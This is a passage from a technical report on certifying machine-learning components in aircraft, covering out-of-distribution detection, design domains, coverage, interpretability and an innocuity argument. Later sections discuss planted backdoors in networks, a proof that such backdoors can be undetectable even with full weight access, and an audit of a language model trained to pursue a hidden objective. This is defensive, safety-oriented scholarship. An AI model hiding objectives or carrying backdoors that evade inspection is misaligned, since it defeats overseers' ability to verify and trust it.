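In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe a small avionics system they built, which shows several kinds of shift at once. Aircraft increasingly use shared computer modules with sockets for lights, sensors and motors, and a worker can plug a device into the wrong socket. ADIMA, their automated detection system, sends a series of currents through the device in each socket and identifies the device from the voltages it records. They tested it with red, green, blue and yellow light-emitting diodes (LEDs), because each colour has a characteristic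 curve of voltage against current.

ADIMA uses two networks. An *autoencoder* checks whether a curve resembles the training data, and a classifier then names the colour. Luettig and colleagues measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves. They randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to validation. The classifier got every one of them right.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The developers trained the classifier until it reached 100% on the validation data, so the score partly reflects when they chose to stop. If they drew individual curves at random, as their description suggests, nearly every LED in the validation data also supplied curves for training, so the validation mostly tested repeat measurements of LEDs already used in training.

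They also tested the classifier on 400 curves from 20 motors, 400 from empty sockets and 1,600 from LEDs that they had aged artificially with excessive current. It was wrong on every motor and every empty socket because its final layer divides 100% probability among the four colours, with no option for "none of these". It was usually 100% confident in its wrong answers, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of the mistakes.

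The aged LEDs are a fairer test of the classifier, because a correct answer was available. It identified 83.3% of them, which leaves about 267 wrong answers in 1,600.

The autoencoder compensated for much of this. It correctly flagged the motors and other clearly foreign inputs. It was less reliable at telling new LEDs from aged ones, labelling 14% of the new ones as aged and 16.5% of the aged ones as new. Luettig and colleagues accept both errors, since an aged LED still lights up and manufacturing variation may shorten a new one's life.

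The most instructive failure appeared while the developers were measuring how temperature affects the curves. They found that their data included a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder accepted it because it behaved electrically like an ordinary blue LED. A stricter threshold would have rejected it only by also rejecting genuine blue LEDs, because the input contained nothing to distinguish the two.

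In ADIMA's safety assessment, a wrong colour has no safety effect, but treating a motor or other foreign device as an LED counts as catastrophic because it could start a fire. So the autoencoder caught the dangerous mistakes in these tests and missed a harmless one. The method doesn't guarantee this, because a foreign device with the same curve as a blue LED would also pass. Luettig and colleagues list the difficulty of identifying every relevant foreign device among the open doubts in their assurance argument for ADIMA.

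### Three ways for a situation to be new

Tests can miss a situation that the component should handle. In the temperature measurements, the classifier got some yellow LEDs wrong at higher temperatures. The measurements went up to 65 °C and the system has to work up to 60 °C, so any mistake below 60 °C shows that the tests missed conditions the system was designed for. The autoencoder's score hardly changed with temperature, so it gave no warning.

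A motor in an LED socket is outside those conditions. Nobody expects the classifier to identify the motor, but something should detect that it is there.

In other cases, each reading stays in its usual range but the relationship between the readings changes. A car on black ice may record ordinary speeds, steering angles and turning rates, but a given steering angle no longer produces the usual turn. Engineers call the rules that link such quantities over time the *dynamics* of the system.

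These cases need different remedies. More test data can fill a gap inside the design conditions, and a filter can block a motor, but both may fail when the dynamics change.

### How engineers write down a design domain

Engineers need a written statement of the conditions for which they design a component, so that they can tell a gap inside those conditions from an input outside them. This set of conditions is called the *operational design domain* (ODD). In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe it by a list of parameters, the allowed range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur. The parameters may concern the environment (temperature, rain, the brightness of a camera image), the operation of the aircraft (altitude, speed, pitch) or the health of the system, such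 as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails.

Their example is a network used during take-off. Its domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the network to altitudes at or above sea level, and other parts of the component must prevent inputs from lower altitudes from reaching it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the engineers meant to include them, the domain is too small, and they may discover this only in service.

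A forgotten parameter is harder to discover than a range that is too narrow. The take-off domain, for example, does not include air temperature. Kaakai and colleagues describe an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, well within the ranges for both speed and altitude. The network gives the response suited to Mach 0.225 because the air is warmer than in the training data. They call such inputs *novelty* data and warn that monitoring in operation may not detect them. To build a monitor that could recognise them, the engineers would need to know which parameter was missing. Errors in data handling can also make an input from outside the domain appear to be inside it, as when a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet.

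### Why completeness is hard to check

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for test data that cover the whole domain and are sufficiently complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every combination of conditions, and representative if they follow the distribution specified for the domain. Representative data support a bound on the probability of harm but contain few rare combinations. Complete data include those combinations but provide little evidence of how often harm would occur. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that the literature still lacks a full process that satisfies both requirements.

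Completeness alone requires a great deal of data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides each parameter's range into bins and counts a combination of bins as covered when at least one test falls into it. The paper applies this method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. Those four parameters alone give about 6.1 million combinations. The database holds 1.97 million recorded states, so it could cover less than a third of the combinations even if every state fell into a different one.

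Physical limits reduce the number of combinations that need testing. In VerticalCAS neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 3,200 feet a minute, so in five seconds they can close a vertical gap of only about 530 feet. If they are 1,500 feet apart with five seconds to go, they cannot collide, so that combination doesn't need a test. Stefani and colleagues use constraints like this to remove roughly 60% of the combinations. Their method then lists the remaining combinations that the existing tests don't cover, and engineers can turn these into new tests.

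Stefani and colleagues point out that even full coverage does not establish correct behaviour. One test per bin checks only one point in each bin, and the function can behave differently at nearby points. Smaller bins reduce this risk but multiply the number of combinations.

Bins also cover only the parameters that somebody has named. A runway test programme could test every combination of brightness, rain and crosswind and still not include snow along one edge. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and instead calls for the tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. This goal is reasonable, but it relies on the designers' judgement of what is essential.

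### Building the domain from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order and derive the domain from recordings. Around each recorded point i they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into one score:

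α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

The score is close to 1 if x lies near at least one recorded point or near enough to several. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets the threshold by holding back some recordings and choosing a value that excludes at most a stated share of them, such as 10%. Engineers can also supply points that must stay outside the domain, and the method narrows the bell-shaped functions until those points are excluded.

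Christensen and colleagues tried this on a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the true domain. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true domain. But with the 10% threshold, it accepted only 59% of the sampled conditions inside the true domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

These figures don't contradict the 10% limit, which the method guarantees only for new points from the same source as the recordings. Some of the validation samples were instead drawn uniformly from the whole domain, including large regions that the recordings don't cover.

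Rejecting valid conditions is usually the safer mistake, although it makes the component less available. The greater danger is that the method will include an unsafe condition that appears in the recordings. Christensen and colleagues state that their domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The method also cannot add a parameter that nobody recorded.

### When the inputs still look normal

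*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) defines *unknown unknowns* as situations that did not occur in development or testing and that change a system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of its data away from normal.

Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an automatically generated summary of a paper, gives a formal version of the problem, in which the distribution of the readings stays the same over a period while the coefficients of the equations behind them change. For example, a controller's command u might be equally likely to be 1 or −1, with a response y that normally equals u. If a fault reverses the response, so that y = −u, each quantity still takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, but u and y now have opposite signs. A detector that examined u and y together would catch this immediately, so whether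 the case counts as "no shift" depends on which distribution someone checks. In real systems with many variables and delays, the relevant relationship is much harder to find.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both. According to Papernotes, six simulate drones, an F8 aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real data on a blocked tube in a drug-delivery device and on epileptic seizures.

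Existing anomaly detectors did much worse on these benchmarks than their published scores suggest. Banerjee and Gupta attribute many of those scores to two lenient evaluation practices. One is *point adjustment*, which credits a detector with finding a whole anomalous period if it flags a single moment of it. The other uses the test data and their correct labels to set the alarm threshold. When both practices were used, even a method with no training could match or beat the leading detectors.

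Their own method, SPIE-AD, estimates the equations that govern the system from each stretch of data and raises an alarm when the coefficients leave their normal range. It needs no examples of faults and beat the earlier methods on all eight benchmarks. Papernotes reports the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are justified with the share of events detected, on a scale up to 100. These are five of the benchmarks, without point adjustment:

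| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Aircraft (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked drug-delivery tube, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The drop to about 70 on real data means the method still misses events or raises false alarms fairly often. The method also requires a system whose behaviour follows reasonably simple equations, so it suits an insulin pump or an aircraft's control surfaces much better than a network that interprets camera images.

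### Scores and thresholds

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In ADIMA, an autoencoder compresses the voltage curve through a layer of two neurons and then reconstructs it. The score is the mean squared error between the original curve and the reconstruction. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct LED curves well in training, so a high score suggests another kind of device.

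Luettig and colleagues found that intact LEDs typically scored at most 0.00006 and aged but working ones at most 0.0001. Unknown devices scored up to 0.1, and empty sockets 10 or more. These limits explain the pattern of errors. Empty sockets are easy to separate from LEDs because they score more than 100,000 times higher, but the limits for intact and aged LEDs differ by less than a factor of two. The developers derived the limits from test data on aged and broken LEDs, motors and empty sockets, so the good results on motors are weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a kind of device that nobody had tried.

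Engineers can also exploit underspecification by training several networks with different seeds and using their disagreement as a warning score. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. For example, even a large set of colour classifiers trained on ADIMA's curves would probably all have called the odd green LED blue.

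A learned measure of uncertainty can itself become less accurate on data unlike its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines *probes*, small models that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is reliable. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.63 on data like its training data and 0.35 on different tasks.

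*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) finds a similar weakness in prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. Under a shift, they contained it less often. The benchmark's conclusions are explicitly limited to the datasets it tested, and some of those had only a few points beyond the most severe shift.

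### Why no detector works against every alternative

Unless a detector rejects every input, there are distributions it will miss entirely, and better scores cannot change this. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, and let ε be its false-alarm rate, the probability that it rejects an input from the design distribution P. If a distribution Q produces only inputs in A, the detector never raises an alarm on Q, however much Q differs from P. An alarm that ignored the input and went off at random with probability ε would catch a share ε of the cases. So in the worst case, a detector with a fixed threshold does worse than random alarms with the same false-alarm rate.

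Inputs in A can look familiar and still be unsafe, as the odd green LED shows. The average error can also rise when familiar inputs change in frequency. The runway network's filter should accept night pictures, because the training data included them, but the network's estimates are much worse at night. If an airline flew only at night, the average error would rise to the night level even though all the pictures were familiar.

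A claim about a detector therefore has to name the alternatives it covers, such as motors and empty sockets, and give evidence for each. For Innocuity, the detector needs to reject every situation in B, where the network's output would do harm. That includes familiar pictures for which the estimate would steer the aircraft off the runway. The detector can accept an unfamiliar picture if the estimate is harmless. A score that measures only how unusual an input is cannot identify B by itself, because B depends on what the network will output and what the aircraft will do with that output.

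## Can the parts of a network that serve no requirement be found?

Under the reading by parts, engineers must list everything in the implementation that serves no recorded requirement. For an ordinary program, they can do this by linking requirements to lines of code and then looking for lines without a link. For networks, researchers have looked for other things to list, such as unused neurons, gaps in the training data or the steps of the network's computation.

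### How ordinary software exposes surplus code

DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that this tracing ensures that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extraneous. *Structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests run. Official guidance quoted in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes structural coverage as a means to "support demonstration of absence of unintended functions".

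Suppose a program limits how far an aircraft's nose wheel may turn. The requirements set the limit at 10 degrees below 30 knots and at 3 degrees otherwise. The programmer writes five lines:

```
limit = 3
if speed < 30:
    limit = 10
if service_code == 4711:
    limit = 60
```

Two tests, one at 20 knots and one at 80, check both requirements, and the program passes. But the tests run only four of the five lines, so *statement coverage* is 80%, and somebody has to explain the remaining line. Perhaps mechanics need it in the hangar and nobody wrote down the requirement, or perhaps it is left over from another aircraft. The developers either add a requirement and a test or delete the code.

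*Decision coverage* also requires every decision to come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) adds tests in which each condition within a decision changes the outcome by itself. Suppose the programmer had dropped the last two lines and written "if speed < 30 or service_mode" on the second line. The same two tests would then run every line and produce both outcomes, but MC/DC would also require, for example, two tests at 80 knots, with service mode off and on. No requirement mentions service mode, so needing these tests reveals the gap. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adding decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A.

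Even MC/DC can miss surplus behaviour. The line "limit = 3 + 57 * (speed == 113)" sets the limit to 60 degrees at exactly 113 knots and to 3 degrees at every other speed. It has no branch, so a test at 80 knots runs the whole line without revealing the 60-degree limit. Structural coverage exposes an unrequired function only if that function has some code of its own.

### Why one picture can cover a whole network

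The program that runs a neural network is a short loop. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. The same few lines would compute all 160 neurons of a network like the runway one. A single picture runs every line, and since some sums will be positive and others negative, it also produces both outcomes of the only decision, whether to replace a sum with zero. One test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

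Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology goes further in *Assured Autonomy* (2021) and states that MC/DC cannot be used for neural networks. Engineers can still calculate it for the loop, but the result is worthless because, as Kuhn points out, the code stays the same while the weights vary. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network would be useless but the coverage would still be complete.

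Tracing requirements to weights fails too. Changing the weight between one pixel and one neuron alters that neuron's sum on every picture in which the pixel isn't black. Whenever the neuron is active, the change affects both the distance and the angle, so the weight can't be assigned to just one requirement. Durand and colleagues add that a weight's effect depends on the input, because different inputs activate different neurons. They treat the network as a black box, tracing the data instead and judging the network by its performance, which means they give up assessing it part by part.

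### Unintended behaviour that comes from the data

Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that engineers associate unintended behaviour in ordinary software with an identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code, whereas in a learned component such behaviour may emerge from the training data. An input unlike those data can activate the network in a new way and produce a dangerous output.

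In his later slides, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer therefore looks for unintended behaviour among the inputs. It can appear between training points, under small disturbances around them, or near the edge of the operational design domain. For example, Cofer and two co-authors analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with a tool that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. The network always turned its own aircraft away when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The developers can learn from this which situation to fix, but not which neuron to delete.

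If surplus behaviour comes from the data, a gap in the data may be the closest equivalent to an untested line of code. Kuhn describes a network that detects aeroplanes in satellite pictures. When trained on 21,151 pictures of Southern California, it did worse on 10,849 pictures of Northern California. When trained on the smaller northern set, it did not do worse on the southern one. To compare the two sets, each of 12 features of the pictures was divided into three ranges, and pairs of values were examined. Of the pairs in the northern set, 12% never occurred in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. This would explain why the larger set prepared the network less well for the other region, though Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more study.

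Luettig and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that lie inside the operational design domain but outside the training distribution. Späth and Daw also worked on unseen points within the operating conditions in a 2024 paper. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for detecting unintended behaviour before deployment. Such a search produces a list of situations, but Luettig and colleagues point out that a person still has to decide whether the network's behaviour in each one is undesirable. The list also omits any parameter that the engineers forgot.

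### Neurons that never switch on

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a direct substitute for code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test. In every network they examined, ten random inputs ran all the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons. They then searched for inputs that activated more neurons and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors, including cases where a car would have steered into a guard rail.

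A neuron that no test activates looks much like a line that no test runs. Recall the faulty runway network g, whose estimates are perfect within 3 metres of the centre line and badly wrong farther to the right:

g(x) = x − 2 · max(0, x − 3)

Its one extra neuron computes max(0, x − 3) and stays at zero in every test within 3 metres. Neuron coverage would expose it, and deleting it would repair the network. But the same function can also be written as

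g(x) = 6 − x − 2 · max(0, 3 − x)

The two networks behave identically on every input, giving 2 at 2 metres and −4 at 10 metres, for example, but only the first has a part that looks surplus. In the second, the neuron is active in every test closer than 3 metres, so neuron coverage is complete. The neuron switches off where the estimates start to go wrong, so deleting it would ruin the correct estimates and leave the wrong ones unchanged.

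Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg met the same difficulty in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), where they tried to remove *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and can trigger later. They deleted neurons that were dormant on ordinary inputs. This worked against attackers who did not expect it, but one who did could use the same neurons for both the ordinary and the planted behaviour. Retraining the network on clean data after the deletions also removed some of these backdoors, in the best cases completely.

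A neuron that is dormant during testing may also be needed for something the tests missed, such as recognising snow, in which case deleting it would create a hazard.

Later studies found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test suites designed to increase coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards certain outputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had already argued that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the accompanying search for inputs that fool a network.

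Researchers have tried stricter criteria, such as requiring each neuron to be on in at least one test and off in another. This would expose the second version of g. But a criterion that a few pictures can satisfy reveals little, because a harmful output may depend on a combination of neurons. Testing every combination is impossible, since 160 neurons have up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁴⁸.

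### Rules drawn from activation patterns

Activation patterns can be more useful for identifying safe behaviour than for finding surplus parts. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues look for rules of the form "whenever these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property". If each neuron outputs its sum unchanged when on and zero when off, fixing which neurons are on makes the network a linear function of its input. A tool can then check the rule for every input that produces the pattern, including inputs that nobody tested. Gopinath and colleagues apply the method to networks that read handwritten digits and networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

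For the second version of g, one such rule is that the estimate is exactly right whenever the neuron is on. In operation, an engineer could use this rule to distrust any estimate made while the neuron is off. Cofer includes this kind of inference in a toolbox for trustworthy machine learning, and the 2020 slides propose run-time monitors that check for activation patterns linked to poor performance.

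These rules certify only regions of the input space, so an argument for innocuity must cover the remaining inputs some other way. A rule can also be true without being useful. No tool can check from the weights alone that a camera network's estimate is within 0.3 metres of the aircraft's real position, because the weights don't define where the aircraft is.

### What interpretability can explain

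Interpretability research tries to describe what a trained network computes in terms that people understand. A *feature* is a pattern of activity, often spread over many neurons, that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as the bright edge of a runway. One neuron may contribute to many features. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that together perform a step of the computation. If engineers could divide a network completely into circuits, they could try to trace each one to a requirement, and any circuit that matched no requirement would be surplus.

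Much of this research concerns language models, which are far larger than the runway network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for a small language model, with features in place of many of the original neurons. The substitute chose the same next word as the original in about half of the cases. To study a single prompt, they added correction terms, which have no explanation, to make the two match exactly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a larger model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the method captured only part of what the model was doing.

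Another approach is to train networks whose parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar quality. But sparse models need much more computation to reach the same ability.

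An engineer could take this idea further and install only the circuit. The product would then not contain the rest of the network, so nobody would need to explain that part. The circuit would still need its own safety argument, because removing the rest changes the outputs on some inputs. Installing only the circuit seems more realistic for a component with 160 neurons and two outputs than for a language model.

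Inspection is better at finding a behaviour than at showing that there is none. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. Suppose, generously, that inspection finds three out of four hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that a component contains one, a clean inspection lowers this to

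0.1 · 0.25 / (0.1 · 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

This is useful evidence, but a level A component needs far more. The detection rate for behaviours that nobody planted is also hard to know, because nobody can count the ones every team missed.

### Why the unexplained remainder matters

Write the network's output as f(x) = e(x) + r(x), where e(x) is what the explanation predicts and r(x) is the remainder. Suppose that a runway network's distance estimates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and that the explanation accounts for 99% of their variance. This sounds nearly complete. But the remainder could be zero on 9,999 pictures out of 10,000 and 15 metres on the last one, because

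0.0001 · 15² / 1.5² = 0.01

An error of 15 metres would take the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. An average score can't rule out such an error, and the pictures with a large remainder may be the unusual ones that matter for innocuity. Luettig and colleagues similarly argue that methods that summarise a model's overall behaviour can miss how it responds in extreme conditions.

To support a claim of absence, engineers need a limit on r(x) that holds for every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted something similar in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their understanding of very small networks, trained to pick the largest of several numbers, to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Better understanding gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no visible structure accumulated.

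In the runway example, suppose engineers can explain the contribution of each of 160 neurons to the distance estimate to within 5 centimetres. If the errors were independent, they would typically add up to about 0.6 metres or less. But a proof has to cover the case where all the errors have the same sign, which gives 8 metres, twice the 4-metre error at which harm began in the earlier example. The network may well be harmless, but this explanation is too imprecise to prove it.

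### Planted behaviour that no inspection can find

Better tools could shrink the remainder, but for some models inspection has a limit that better tools cannot remove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They consider a malicious trainer who delivers a model with a backdoor. For certain training methods, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and the training data. If D is any such test, then

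|P(D accepts an honest model) − P(D accepts a planted model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the security parameter k grows. The theorem assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

An inspection procedure that approves 95% of honest models of this kind will therefore also approve about 95% of planted ones, and one that never approves a planted model will reject practically every honest one. This applies to efficient proof methods too, because a sound method never proves a harmful model harmless and so can prove practically no honest model harmless either.

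The strongest result, that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who sees the weights, covers only particular and fairly simple training methods. For models in general, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the weaker result that a tester who can only run the model cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This is a problem for the black-box approach of Durand and colleagues, who argue that the finished model and an independent test set are enough for certification. Their approach may be adequate for an honest supplier's mistakes, but it gives no protection against a supplier who plants such a backdoor.

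The theorem concerns someone who deliberately plants a backdoor and keeps a secret that makes it work, so it does not imply that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour. It also does not prevent an engineer from certifying a particular network, especially a small one, or from choosing a design that is easier to check. Engineers can also reduce the risk by controlling who trains the model. Durand and colleagues recommend recording the data, the starting weights and the random seeds so that a second organisation can repeat the training and compare the results. If the trainer might be malicious, someone else should also choose the seeds.

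### Removing a behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even if nobody can detect it. Their methods only need to run the model, and they rely on known structure in the correct answers.

A simplified case shows how this works. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and let sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 999 + 1 = 0. Suppose that the correct answer is always some fixed multiple of the input, and that a model f gives it for 99% of inputs. The user wants the answer for x but fears that x may be one of the bad inputs. So the user picks a random number r and calculates

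f(x + r) − f(r)

If both answers are correct, the difference is the correct answer for x. Since r is random, x + r is random too, and each has only a 1% chance of being a bad input. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, for any x. Repeating this with 21 random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to less than one in a trillion. The method doesn't require knowing which inputs are bad or why, so it works equally well whether the behaviour was planted or arose by accident in training.

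Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for cases where the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for another class of functions with a simple mathematical structure. An aircraft's distance from the runway centre line has no such simple relation to the grey values in a camera picture. For example, adding the grey values of two pictures does not produce a picture of an aircraft at the sum of the two distances. An engineer who knew such a simple rule for the correct answer would also have much less need for a neural network.

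## Can harm be ruled out by listing every way the component could fail?

Engineers who cannot list a network's surplus parts could instead list the ways the network might cause harm and deal with each one. Researchers at General Electric (GE) have written the most explicit argument of this kind so far for neural networks, in work for the FAA. They published it in 2023 and published a revised version in July 2026.

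### Two premises for a battery monitor

The first version concerns the level D battery monitor from the beginning of this report. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes a battery that powers an aircraft's flight data recorder for 10 minutes after the aircraft's own power fails. One neural network estimates the battery's charge, and another estimates its health, which declines as it ages. The monitor triggers a recharge when the estimated charge falls to 30% and a maintenance request when the estimated health falls to 70%.

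The safety assessment identified two minor failure conditions for this power supply. It might fail to provide backup power, or it might provide power when nobody needs it. A network can easily contribute to the loss of backup power. If the battery holds 25% of its charge and the network estimates 35%, the monitor does not start a recharge, and the recorder may stop early after a power failure.

Paul and colleagues had no way to identify the parts of a network that its requirements do not call for, so they based the case for Innocuity on two premises about failures. In slight paraphrase:

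- **C1:** the safety assessment identifies every failure mode of the component that could lead to an unacceptable impact.
- **C2:** the component's requirements mitigate the effects of every failure mode on that list.

Paul and colleagues combine C1 and C2 with Correctness, which means that the component meets its requirements. If some part of the network had an unacceptable impact, it would have to do so through some failure mode. By C1 that failure mode is on the list, by C2 a requirement mitigates it, and by Correctness the component meets that requirement. The impact therefore cannot happen, and they conclude "by contradiction" that no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

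They call this an "ad-hoc solution", for use until somebody finds a principled way to identify a network's parts. They also point out that a product needs all three Overarching Properties for approval, so the case for Innocuity can rely on Correctness.

The proposed evidence for a level D system is modest. A reviewer confirms that the component's safety assessment identifies all the failure modes, then checks that the requirements mitigate each one. Both steps follow existing practice for aircraft systems. But the search for failure modes changed the design by adding requirements, because the monitor must never leave a decision to a network whose inputs lie outside the bounds of its training data.

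### Which premise carries the weight?

If C1, C2 and Correctness all hold, no harm can follow, so any doubt about the conclusion must be about the premises. The argument covers harm from any part, so it does not need to separate required parts from surplus ones. Its conclusion is therefore broader than Holloway's statement of Innocuity and close to the reading by behaviour.

Correctness applies only under foreseeable operating conditions, whereas Innocuity has no such limit. Suppose the charge estimate must be within 5 percentage points of the truth, and the network is that accurate in all the conditions its developers know about. If an aircraft then spends a night in colder weather than anyone planned for, the network can be off by 20 points without violating Correctness. The proof by contradiction fails here because nobody has claimed the component meets its requirements in such cold. The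 argument therefore establishes innocuity only for the conditions that Correctness covers.

The evidence is finite even for those conditions. The case for Correctness includes the premise that the *qualification data*, a separate dataset for the final checks, adequately represent the operating conditions. Paul and colleagues concede that this may be impossible to guarantee when continuous quantities define the conditions, as temperature and voltage do here. They trained the charge network on data from one battery and show its performance on three others. Four batteries are enough to demonstrate the method, but an airline would install many more, which would age in different ways.

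Correctness is also easy to overlook, because it appears in the explanation of the Innocuity argument but not in its two listed premises. This may explain how, in Daw and Holloway's account, the battery monitor could have Innocuity without a full demonstration of Correctness. If Innocuity depends on Correctness, then strictly speaking the developers had established only C1 and C2.

The difficulty with C2 is the word "mitigate". A proof by contradiction works only if mitigation prevents the unacceptable impact altogether, but engineers often use the word for measures that make a failure rarer or less severe. In that case the argument becomes a sum. Let m₁ to m_k be the probabilities of harm that remain after mitigation for the k failure conditions on the list, and let u be the probability of harm from everything that is not on it. The total probability of harm p then satisfies

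p ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k + u

Suppose the list has 20 entries and each leaves a probability of harm of 1 in 100 billion per landing. Together they add at most 1 in 5 billion. If unlisted failures add 1 in a million, they account for nearly all of the risk, and further work on the 20 entries would barely reduce it. C1 amounts to the claim that u, the contribution from unlisted failures, is zero.

C1 is therefore the most important premise, and it is a claim about what the component will do on inputs nobody has seen. A reviewer cannot check for missing entries in the same way as they check the entries on a list. In a footnote to the 2026 report, Paul and colleagues acknowledge that for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments it is "hard to mathematically prove" that the list is complete. They also describe their published list as representative and say they left out other failure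 conditions as beyond the scope of the project.

Engineers can at least estimate how many failure conditions a list is missing. Suppose two teams work separately. One finds 20 failure conditions, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all failure conditions, the total is 25. The teams have listed 23 between them, so about two are missing. But this assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Teams with the same training and experience will tend to overlook the same conditions, which makes the estimate of missing conditions too low.

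### Why a wrong answer now counts as a failure

For the 2026 version, GE's researchers wanted a harder test than a battery monitor. They chose the hypothetical runway system and assumed design assurance level A. Their safety assessment gives examples of failure conditions at three levels, all of which they class as catastrophic:

| Level | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
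| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
| Camera subsystems | No estimates from any of them | The flight management system may not find the runway's direction |
| Camera subsystems | Dangerously misleading estimates from the combined set | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
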